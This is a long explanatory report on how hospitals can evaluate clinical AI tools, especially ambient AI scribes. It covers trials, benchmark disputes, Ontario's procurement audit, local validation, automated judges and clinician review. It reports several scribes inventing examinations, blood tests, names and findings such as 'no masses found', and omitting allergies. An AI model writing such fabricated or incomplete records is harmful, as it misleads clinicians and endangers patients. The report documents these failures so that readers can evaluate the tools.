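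The adjusted difference was not statistically significant. The researchers estimate an effect between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Part of the gain may be better writing, because the experts judged what clinicians had written and the tool comments on that same text. Measures that depend less on wording changed little. The groups did not clearly differ in antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescribing, or diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition.

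**Alerts.** The experts also reviewed 1,000 "red" alerts, the most serious kind.

| Question about the 1,000 alerts | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly in 91.8%; to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%; neutral in the rest |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3%, not at all in 23.2% |
| Was the clinician's response to it justified? | Yes in 28.4%, no in 71.6% |

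Most of the advice was good, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it, so much of the possible benefit seems to have been lost, as in Wu and colleagues' trial.

Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms but not about rare ones, because detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

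Such trials generally face a trade-off, described in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to the model, such as a better plan, and outcomes that matter more, such as death, but depend on many other things. The chosen outcome can also miss a real benefit. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Missing that defect might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days.

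The trial is the best available evidence on patients' outcomes, but its setting was very different from the invented hospital. The clinics were urban, private and outpatient, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work, which may have left less to improve. Hospital doctors have more training than clinical officers and may gain less. Their patients are also much sicker, so both good and bad advice could have larger effects.

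### What the makers have published

Companies that sell these tools publish many test results, and the results tend to favour whoever was involved in the test.

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., June 2026) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models and found that the general models performed better. A peer reviewer of the first version saw "fundamental flaws" in the design. The reviewers' main worry was that the benchmark answers might have been in the general models' training data. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the researchers responded by adding 100 questions based on real queries from doctors, and that physicians graded the answers without knowing which product had produced them. The general models still performed better.

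OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system for a competing product and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, said they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results. The dispute over motives doesn't show whether the scores were right. UpToDate's more useful objection is that the sample was small and that outsiders can't repeat the test because the researchers released only some of the questions.

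A rival preprint reached the opposite conclusion. In Feng (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 149 physicians compared answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, plus 187 from a public benchmark. OpenEvidence performed best. Spichak reports that none of the researchers was affiliated with the company, but that it helped to collect the data and paid the physicians. The graders did not know which product had produced each answer, which limits favouritism. However, doctors probably ask OpenEvidence the kinds of question it handles well, so taking test questions from its own query log probably favoured it.

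OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians together with HealthBench Professional, a new benchmark it also made. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4, also made by OpenAI, beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

| Test | Who was behind it | What it compared | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwanath | Researchers at NYU Langone | OpenEvidence and UpToDate with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | General models |
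| Feng | Outside researchers, with OpenEvidence's help and money | OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenEvidence |
| Wu and colleagues | Researchers mainly at Stanford and Harvard | Four clinical tools with general models | Clinical tools |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 with physicians | GPT-5.4 |
| MedQA results in TechTarget | OpenEvidence | Its new model with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenEvidence |

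Wu and colleagues' result deserves the most weight in comparing clinical tools with general models. They found the clinical tools safer, even though several of the researchers have consulted for Google or Google DeepMind, which make general models.

The Claude results in the table are for general models. A clinician version may have different instructions and sources, so a hospital considering one should ask Anthropic for test results for that product.

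Companies can advertise conflicting results from the same independent study. In July 2026, Doximity's head of medical AI, Mullie (2026), announced in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* that Doximity had ranked first for safety in the NOHARM study. Two weeks later, AMBOSS (2026) announced in *Independent benchmark* that AMBOSS had ranked first. Wu and colleagues had found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four clinical tools. OpenEvidence (2026) advertised a different finding from the same study, that physicians with a free choice used it more than all other outside chatbots combined. This finding measures popularity, and only some of the tools that physicians chose were associated with better plans.

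Researchers also disagree about how much evidence these products need. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that the evidence is insufficient to claim that any of them improves patients' outcomes. Adam Rodman, who worked on both Goh and colleagues' trial and NOHARM, sees OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference materials, which nobody necessarily expects to affect outcomes. That view is reasonable for looking up a drug dose, but less convincing for the clinical decisions that made up more than half of the OpenEvidence queries in Harvard's study. OpenEvidence cautions that benchmarks test a model without a doctor, whereas doctors use its product to aid their own judgment.

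### Old results and current products

Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4, and Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Current models are far more capable, so a hospital should not cite either study as proof that AI can't diagnose well or help patients. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to reason better.

A product built on a stronger model still needs its own validation, because it adds instructions, sources and a screen, each of which can change the answer. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a prompt that asked for complete recommendations improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse. Doctors at the invented hospital would type cases in by hand. When the researchers did this, the products scored lower than they did through an automated connection in every available comparison, though the researchers ran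 the tests at different times.

A better model would not fix every weakness that the trials found. If Penda had replaced GPT-4o with a model that never gave unsafe advice, that would have removed the 4.2% of red alerts that experts considered unsafe or inappropriate. But that alone would not have made clinicians act on the 23.2% they ignored. No published benchmark measures how the hospital's own doctors would respond to "insights".

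## Choosing a product and testing it before use

Ontario approved 20 ambient scribes for its health professionals to buy, although every one had made errors in the province's tests. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) reports that the accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of the score in the procurement. A hospital can avoid most of Ontario's mistakes with a better contract and a test on its own kinds of visit. But no test that a hospital can realistically run will show that serious errors are rare enough to ignore.

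### How Ontario came to approve the scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran the recordings through their AI scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies then assessed the notes.

| Fault in the notes | Approved scribes with the fault, out of 20 |
|---|---|
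| Fabricated information, such as blood tests nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed mental health details in both tests | 6 |

Some notes included the phrase "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. That kind of error can do more harm than a garbled word, because the next doctor may see no reason to check for masses.

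These results had little effect on which vendors were approved. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points overall but had no minimum score in any category, so a vendor could be approved even if its scribe scored zero for accuracy. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Supply Ontario also relied heavily on the vendors' own claims. It asked them to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no outside security audit or certification, and five supplied no assessment of threats and privacy risks. The vendors produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Because a language model can produce different notes from the same recording, a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

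Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors arose in testing, not in real use, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*. He also said that scribes save doctors about five hours a week, well above the savings in the larger studies. Tests are meant to find errors before launch, but they protect patients only if a bad result can change whether a product is used.

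Will Falk, a health care consultant, made a stronger criticism in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). He pointed out that the tests used 2024 scribes, that better ones have since appeared, and that the audit did not examine current use. The table's counts are therefore poor evidence of what an Ontario doctor would get today. However, the evaluators had these results when Supply Ontario approved the products, so the counts are still good evidence about the procurement.

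Falk also argued that without formal governance, clinicians would use consumer tools that nobody manages. One of the auditor's own examples supports him. In September 2024, an unapproved transcription tool used by a former employee of an Ontario hospital recorded patient information at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, bias and security more weight in future, but agreed to set minimum scores and to require the results of bias tests. The minimum scores are probably the more important change, because without them a vendor can make up for bad notes with unrelated strengths.

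### England's registry of suppliers

England has a national list of scribe suppliers but does not test their products centrally. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers in October 2026. It tells buyers that "all assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation".

To join NHS England's self-certified registry for ambient voice technology, a vendor submits a signed declaration, evidence of benefit in the NHS, a document on accuracy and bias, and a pre-recorded video of up to three minutes for each capability. Staff review the submission for completeness, according to NHS England's notice to suppliers, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026). Since the MHRA's ruling in July, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* has asked for registration as a medical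 device only "as applicable".

The registry is useful because an NHS hospital can ask to see what each supplier submitted. However, a listing does not show that anyone outside the company has compared the product's notes with a recording. The videos are weaker evidence than Ontario's tests because the supplier chooses both the conversation and which recording of it to submit. NHS England says it does not endorse any of the suppliers, but a buyer could still mistake a listing for approval.

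Ontario's approach could have worked better than England's. A competent central test with a minimum accuracy score would spare dozens of hospitals from repeating the same work. Each hospital would still need to test products in its own clinics, but it could start from a shorter list.

Hospitals sometimes use pilots to start working with a product before anyone has assessed it properly. The NHS guidance helps by limiting pilots to four months and stating that a pilot does not exempt the supplier from any requirement.

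### Contract terms

A hospital has most bargaining power before it signs. It should get at least these five terms in writing:

| Term | What the contract should say | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model updates | The vendor gives notice before changing the language model, speech recognition or note format, with time to retest | An update can change the error rate without changing the screen |
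| Version records | Each note is traceable to the software version and model that produced it | Staff can find every note that a faulty version wrote |
| Access to transcripts | The hospital can obtain the transcript and audio for a sample of notes, and keep them until reviewers finish | Omissions are visible only against the conversation |
| Error reporting | The vendor logs faults, investigates them by a deadline, and warns the hospital about serious faults at other customers | One hospital may see a rare fault only once |
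| Audit rights | The hospital, or an auditor it chooses, can inspect test results, review instructions and security reports | The vendor's summary may leave out how it counted errors |

The July 2026 letter to hospital boards from NHS England and the MHRA covers audits and model updates but not transcripts or version records, so an English hospital that copies the letter into its contract will still lack both.

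Version records may be the hardest to get. Fox and colleagues had no version numbers from any vendor, so they could label their two batches of notes, from June and August 2026, only by date. A hospital without version numbers could not tell whether a rise in errors came from an update or from its own clinics.

Access to audio conflicts with privacy. If the vendor normally deletes recordings after a week, as OLVG's system does, the hospital can arrange in the contract to keep a small random sample for longer. It must tell patients about that use.

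The contract should also set consequences for breaking its terms, such as letting the hospital suspend payment or leave if the vendor changes the model without notice. The hospital should remove any clause that limits what it can publish about the product, such as those in the Veterans Affairs researchers' contracts. Terms can also improve after signing. Supply Ontario says all its current scribe contracts now require an annual security audit report.

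### A local validation, step by step

*Local validation* means testing a tool on a hospital's own patients, staff and workflows before relying on it. Suppose the invented hospital has chosen a scribe and wants to test its note-drafting, with "insights" off. It needs notes from both staged consultations and a random sample of real visits. Staged consultations are good for exposing faults, because the hospital can make them difficult and knows exactly what the actors said. The random sample is better for estimating how often faults occur. During the test, clinicians should write their own notes as usual and keep the scribe's drafts out of the record.

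**Step 1: choose the cases.** The staged set should concentrate on visits where a scribe is likely to fail and a mistake would matter.

| Kind of visit | What to include | Fault to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Accents and speech difficulties | Speakers who sound like the hospital's patients, including people with speech disorders | Wrong drug names, doses or symptoms |
| Interpreter | Remarks in both languages, and one that the interpreter leaves out | Missing facts, or statements assigned to the wrong person |
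| Telephone visit | A symptom that a doctor would normally examine | An invented physical examination |
| Complex medication | A dose that changes during the visit, a stopped drug, an allergy mentioned in passing | An old dose, or a missing allergy |
| Several problems at once | A mental health concern raised among physical complaints | The concern missing from the note |

In one telephone consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. The scribe's note still included a physical examination section that described the rash. A hospital that tests only face-to-face visits would miss this fault.

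Someone who does not know which faults the team expects should write some of the scripts. Otherwise the test will cover only the problems the team has already thought of. Staff themselves should also play the recordings to the scribe, and play a few several times to see how much the notes vary.

The second step is for the team to write its review rules. It should do this before anyone sees a note, because the same notes can look mostly sound or almost all faulty depending on the rule. The rules should settle questions that reviewers would otherwise argue about later, such as whether an allergy counts as recorded if it appears in the history but not in the allergy list, or whether the scribe may write "diabetes" when the patient mentioned only insulin. The team should also write down what result would make it reject the product, because a fair limit is much harder to set after the executives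 have seen a good demonstration.

In step 3, someone who has not seen the scribe's note listens to the recording of each visit and lists the facts that a note should contain. Reviewers then look for each fact in the note. This is slow, but reviewers who start with the note tend to check only what it contains. The list should come from the audio rather than the scribe's transcript, because speech-recognition errors in the transcript also appear in the note.

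The clinician's note is also an unreliable answer key for testing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. A good note can leave out some of what people said, so the list of facts used for testing should separate essential facts from background.

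**Step 4: Two clinicians check each note without seeing each other's answers.** A third person settles disagreements. If the hospital is comparing products, or the scribe with its own doctors, the reviewers should not know who or what wrote each note. The team should also plant known errors in a few notes. If the reviewers find only half of the planted errors, they have probably missed about half of the real ones.

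**The fifth step is to grade each error's severity**, because a missing penicillin allergy should count more than a wrong pronoun. The team could use three grades: errors that could change treatment and cause serious harm, errors that could mislead a later reader, and errors that only look careless. Each grade needs a written definition with examples. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of facts without written rules, the models' agreement was 0.18, little better than chance. With a written rubric, agreement was 0.66, although this was a different pair of models grading a larger set. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to 32 findings. They matched the existing grades on 25 and were never more than one grade away.

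In step 6, the committee decides whether to approve the AI scribe for each kind of visit. A scribe might pass in ordinary clinic visits but fail in visits with interpreters, and the committee can then approve it for the first but not the second. The committee should record its decision with the test date, the settings, and the version if the vendor will provide it. The hospital should keep the staged recordings to replay whenever the vendor changes the model.

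"Insights" needs a separate test. A reviewer can check a note against a recording, but judging a suggested diagnosis requires knowing what was wrong with the patient, which may take weeks to establish.

### Using AI to check the notes

Clinicians' time is expensive, so vendors and hospitals are turning to automated judges. In this approach, a second language model reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. It can check thousands of notes cheaply and is fairly good at detecting false statements, but it is much worse at detecting omissions.

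Fox and colleagues tested this with 495 pairs of notes, each made up of an intact note and a copy with one error. In 202 pairs the error was something added or altered, and in 293 it was a fact removed from the place where the note mainly recorded it. Eight versions of a judge scored the notes, and the researchers counted how often the flawed copy scored lower than the intact one. Random guessing would pick out the flawed copy half the time.

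| | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed note scored lower, across eight judges | 79% to 94% | 50% to 63% |

A hospital would not have an intact copy for comparison, which makes the task harder. When given single notes, the judge that did best in the paired test flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. Two other versions flagged more than 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the complete notes. Asking the judge to look for missing information, rewording the instruction and taking several votes did not solve the problem.

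The researchers think the model missed omissions because the question "is anything missing?" gives it no text to examine. Detection improved when they had the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, similar to step 3. One version caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

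Even at the better figure, the judge would miss most omissions. Suppose 1,500 of the invented hospital's 10,000 weekly notes had an omission, close to the share in Fox and colleagues' audit. At those rates the judge would find about 550 of them, miss about 950, and wrongly flag about 530 complete notes. The real numbers could be quite different, because the researchers had to recalibrate the judge when they moved from their test set to real scribe notes.

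The results do not favor Composo, the researchers' employer, whose own judge scored 52% on omissions, barely better than guessing. The researchers gave the eight judges no extra time to reason, to match ordinary commercial use. They also ran two of the designs on another company's model. With that model, one design caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, so better models may narrow the gap. Human reviewers also miss omissions, but in a study the researchers cite, physicians missed them about as often as they missed other errors.

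For now, a hospital can reasonably use an automated judge to look for invented or altered facts and have clinicians check for omissions. If a vendor offers a judge's score as proof of quality, the hospital should ask how many deliberate omissions the judge detected in testing and how many complete notes it wrongly flagged.

### How many notes to check

If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen notes and find no serious errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is no higher than 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. When reviewers find no serious errors, dividing 3 by the number of notes checked gives the approximate upper limit.

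One percent sounds low, but at 10,000 notes a week it allows 100 serious errors every week.

| Notes checked, with no serious error found | Upper 95% limit on the rate | Serious errors a week that this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If the reviewers found one serious error in the 300 notes, the limit would rise to about 1.6%. The shortcut does not work for samples as small as Ontario's two recordings, but an exact calculation shows that a scribe with no mistakes in two randomly chosen notes could still make mistakes in up to 78% of its notes.

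These limits assume that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit for 300 clean notes is 2%, or 200 errors a week. They also assume that the notes are independent. Three hundred notes from five doctors in one clinic are much weaker evidence about the hospital than 300 from across its departments, because the habits of the same few doctors and the acoustics of the same rooms affect all the notes.

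Comparing two products takes far more work. Suppose one scribe makes serious errors in 2% of notes and another in 4%. The hospital would need about 1,140 notes from each product to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every note, the comparison would take 760 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. With only 100 notes from each product, the better scribe could easily look worse by chance.

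Common errors are easier to compare than rare ones. About 360 notes from each product are enough to distinguish one with at least one error in 30% of its notes from one with at least one error in 40%. But the product with fewer errors overall may not have fewer dangerous ones.

### What a small hospital can do

A hospital with one part-time safety officer will not check 2,280 notes, but it can still learn a lot from staged cases, because finding a frequent fault takes far fewer notes than measuring a rare one. If a scribe invents an examination in one in ten telephone visits, there is a 96% chance that the fault will appear at least once in a test with 30 telephone recordings. The recordings take a few days' work, and the hospital can reuse them for every product it considers.

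Small hospitals can also pool their results. If ten hospitals each check 300 notes and none finds a serious error, the combined 3,000 notes give an upper limit of 0.1% for the serious error rate. This works only if the hospitals use the same product version, settings and review standard, and the combined figure may not hold for a hospital whose patients are unusual. Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* describes a programme in England that offers materials for buying and evaluating scribes, and groups in which NHS staff work through problems together. Such a group would be a good place to agree on a shared standard.

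Reviewers with little time can check only allergies and medicines against the recording. These made up the largest group of failures in Fox and colleagues' audit, and checking them is much quicker than checking a whole note. The hospital should not present the result as an overall error rate.

The hospital can also limit the harm from an undetected fault by starting small. If 1% of notes contain a serious error, a clinic that produces 200 notes a week will have two such notes, compared with 100 across a hospital that produces 10,000. The hospital can exclude visits with interpreters until it has tested the product on them, and add each department only after testing the product there. During this period, clinicians still have to check each draft against their memory of the visit before signing it.

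## Clinician review as the main safeguard, and who is liable when it fails

Most exemptions and policies for these tools assume that a clinician will check the output. In experiments, clinicians often missed errors, and in one study they missed about two thirds of the faulty messages drafted by AI. When a missed error injures a patient, the clinician who signed and the hospital where they work are still the first to face liability.

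### How the rules rely on review

California's AB 3030 waives its notice requirement for messages that a provider has read and reviewed. A clinician reviews the output in all five of the MHRA's examples of scribes that are not medical devices. The FDA's fourth criterion is slightly less demanding, because it requires the software to let a professional check the basis for a recommendation but does not require the professional to check it.

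None of these rules sets a standard for how well the review has to work. In *Who audits the AI scribe?* (Fairweather, 2026), an independent expert in healthcare AI argues that the main control depends on busy professionals catching errors in text that looks right, and that nobody routinely measures whether they do. Fox and colleagues also say their audit did not measure which errors a signing clinician would have caught.

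### Experiments on whether clinicians catch errors

The clearest test of diagnostic advice is a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, and they could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors.

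Physicians given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better without it.

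In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, twenty primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained planted errors, and the doctors missed two thirds of these faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and that three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The doctors may have read less carefully than they would at work because no real patient was waiting for these replies, but they probably also had fewer interruptions.

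In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The rate is much lower than Biro and colleagues' two thirds, but the two are not comparable because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. The pathologists had also committed to their own answer first, whereas a doctor who opens a scribe's draft has usually written nothing to compare it with.

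### Experiments on notes and summaries

There is less evidence on notes, and it is mixed. *For the record*, a 2026 review, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the odd words that speech recognition produces are easier to spot than a language model's false sentences.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. One false entry is not enough to estimate how often physicians catch such errors, and a splint is easier to remember than a medication dose.

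In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians working without help caught 50.4% of the omissions in AI-written medical summaries. The study was preliminary and included only three clinicians, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### How many faulty notes remain

At the 31% failure rate in Fox and colleagues' audit, 3,100 of the invented hospital's 10,000 weekly drafts need correcting.

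| Share of faulty notes that review fixes | Faulty notes signed each week |
|---|---|
| One third | About 2,070 |
| Half | 1,550 |
| Four in five | 620 |
| 95% | 155 |

The table assumes that the audit's rate applies to this hospital, which may not be true. It also assumes that clinicians read every draft, catch dangerous faults as often as minor ones, and add no mistakes of their own. The audit's lower rate of 24.8% leaves out invented names and dates. At that rate, if review fixed half the faulty notes, 1,240 would remain.

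Another assumption is that a clinician fixes either every error in a note or none. Fox and colleagues estimated that 177 faulty notes contained about 265 distinct errors, an average of 1.5 per faulty note. If a note has two errors and the clinician has an independent 50% chance of catching each, they fix both only a quarter of the time.

Of the 617 failures in the audit that were graded under a written clinical rubric, 476 were critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. Even so, most faulty notes probably never hurt anyone.

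### Why omissions are harder to catch

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that a lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in a document shows which authority it left out, so the only way to find the gap is to redo the work. Similarly, a doctor can notice a missing symptom only by recalling the conversation unaided, perhaps after seeing several more patients.

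*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also concludes that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, and suggests that doctors may need access to the source. However, Fox and colleagues note that the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, a quarter to a third of each. This may be because a doctor answering a message can reread what the patient wrote, while someone using a scribe often has to rely on memory. So omissions are probably harder to catch in a scribe's notes, but no experiment has shown this directly.

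Some omissions may not matter. In the emergency department study, researchers found six omissions in 50 AI drafts and checked whether the six physicians had included the same items when writing by hand. They had not in 21 of 36 notes. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items were unimportant. It could also mean that doctors and the software overlook the same things, in which case review would not help much.

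The hospital should also require the reviewer to have been at the bedside. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten junior doctors in Ireland after simulated ward rounds with an AI scribe. One doctor suggested that a single intern could check and print all the notes while the others did urgent jobs. That would save time, but an intern who was not at the bedside cannot know what a note left out.

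### Time saved and time spent checking

In the UCLA trial, users of the scribe Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds. At 10,000 notes a week, that would save about 114 hours, but an extra 41 seconds of checking per note would cancel the saving. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. This is longer than the 3 minutes 49 seconds that Nabla's users spent on a whole note, although the tasks and products differed.

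Other studies found the same tension:

- In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases as about as good as their own writing, but review took no less time because they still had to check everything. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox".
- Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. It found that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing a reply.
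- *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed 428 comments from 279 physicians. A few said the notes needed little editing, while others called extensive editing a burden.

A hospital that reports a large time saving should find out whether its clinicians are spending less time typing or less time checking the AI's output. If executives have already filled the saved time with extra appointments, clinicians have no time left for the review that the hospital's policy requires.

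A more reliable scribe may not solve this. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at an MHRA workshop worried that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. Total errors could still fall, but clinicians would catch a smaller share of the rest.

### What improves review

**Links to sources** have the best-documented risk. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians dermatology questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and changing 23 right answers to wrong ones.

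When physicians started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had convincing citations, but the pattern fits earlier research. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

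A link from a sentence in the note to the transcript is easier to check than a link to medical literature, because the doctor only has to check what someone said. It should help doctors spot invented statements, which have no matching words in the transcript. It helps much less with omissions, which leave no sentence to click, or with misheard words, which are also wrong in the transcript.

Highlighting can address omissions. Bedi and colleagues' tool puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags on source sentences that look important but are missing from the summary. With these flags, the share of omissions covered during review rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and review took no longer. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3%, so some of the improvement depends on clinicians acting on the tool's flags.

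The tool works best on short material. For outpatient conversations, it highlighted about 15 source sentences per visit as possible omissions. For hospital discharge summaries based on many notes, it highlighted about 236, or two thirds of the source, which is more than a busy doctor is likely to read. *OmitEHR* (2026) ranks the likely omissions instead. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 hospital summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.8. A doctor using it would therefore have to dismiss several false alarms per summary.

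The hospital can also make the much simpler request that the vendor have the scribe mark missing information as unknown. Fox and colleagues found that scribes instead filled gaps with invented names and other details. If a note read "allergy answer inaudible", the doctor would know exactly what to check.

**Mandatory attestation**, in which a clinician ticks a box to confirm having reviewed the note, has the weakest case. It proves that someone ticked a box. A doctor with 20 notes to sign will tick it 20 times, and the main effect may be to make the doctor easier to blame. Specific questions would probably work better than a general declaration. Fox and colleagues' advice on where to look before signing could become five of them:

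- Do the allergies, medicines and doses match what people said?
- Could this visit have included the examination in the note?
- If the patient's name and sex did not come from the record, did anyone state them?
- Is the diagnosis that the clinician told the patient in the note?
- Does the note record anything as done that the clinician only planned or suggested?

The audit did not test whether these questions raise the catch rate, so a hospital that adopts them should measure it.

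### The argument over training

In *Logging the hazard*, a sponsored feature, Cooper (2026) argues that safety depends on a clinician reading carefully, and that "almost nobody has been trained to do it". Cooper is a general practitioner and the UK and Ireland clinical director at Heidi, which sells an AI scribe. He acknowledges his commercial interest and says that suppliers alone cannot fix the problem.

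He is right that clinicians need to know how these tools fail. A doctor who has never heard of invented telephone examinations has less reason to look for them. But the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse when given flawed advice. This shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, at least with that course and task, though without an untrained comparison group the trial cannot show whether training helped at all.

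Fairweather's point about measurement is a good answer to Cooper. A hospital can record that every clinician attended a course without knowing how many errors they catch. Training also suits vendors, because the hospital pays for it and the software stays the same. A better course would include practice on drafts with planted errors, so that the hospital can measure what share of errors its clinicians catch before and after training.

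### Malpractice claims against the clinician

Suppose the invented hospital's scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy and the doctor signs the note. A month later, a colleague relies on it and prescribes amoxicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. The patient might sue the doctor, the hospital, the vendor or all three.

Fairweather writes that liability "has not moved" and remains with the signing clinician and the organisation that deploys the scribe. In the United States and England, a patient suing a doctor generally must prove that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the injury. Neither country has a general rule that lowers the standard because software wrote the draft.

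A doctor who signed a draft without reading it would be hard to defend. One who read it carefully and missed the allergy has a better case, because the legal test is what a reasonable doctor would have done, not whether the note was perfect. A defence lawyer could cite Biro and colleagues to argue that missing such an error is normal. But a court can find a common practice careless, and the patient's lawyer could reply that doctors who know the drafts are unreliable should check allergies every time.

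The colleague who prescribed amoxicillin may also be liable for not asking about allergies. A wrong note can hurt a doctor even in an unrelated case. If the note describes an examination that never happened, the doctor has signed a false record, which makes the rest of their evidence less believable.

### The hospital's own duty

Hospitals are normally liable for their employees' negligence. Many doctors in the United States are not hospital employees, so the hospital's own duty to patients matters more there. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a hospital could itself be negligent, and courts in many other states have since accepted the idea.

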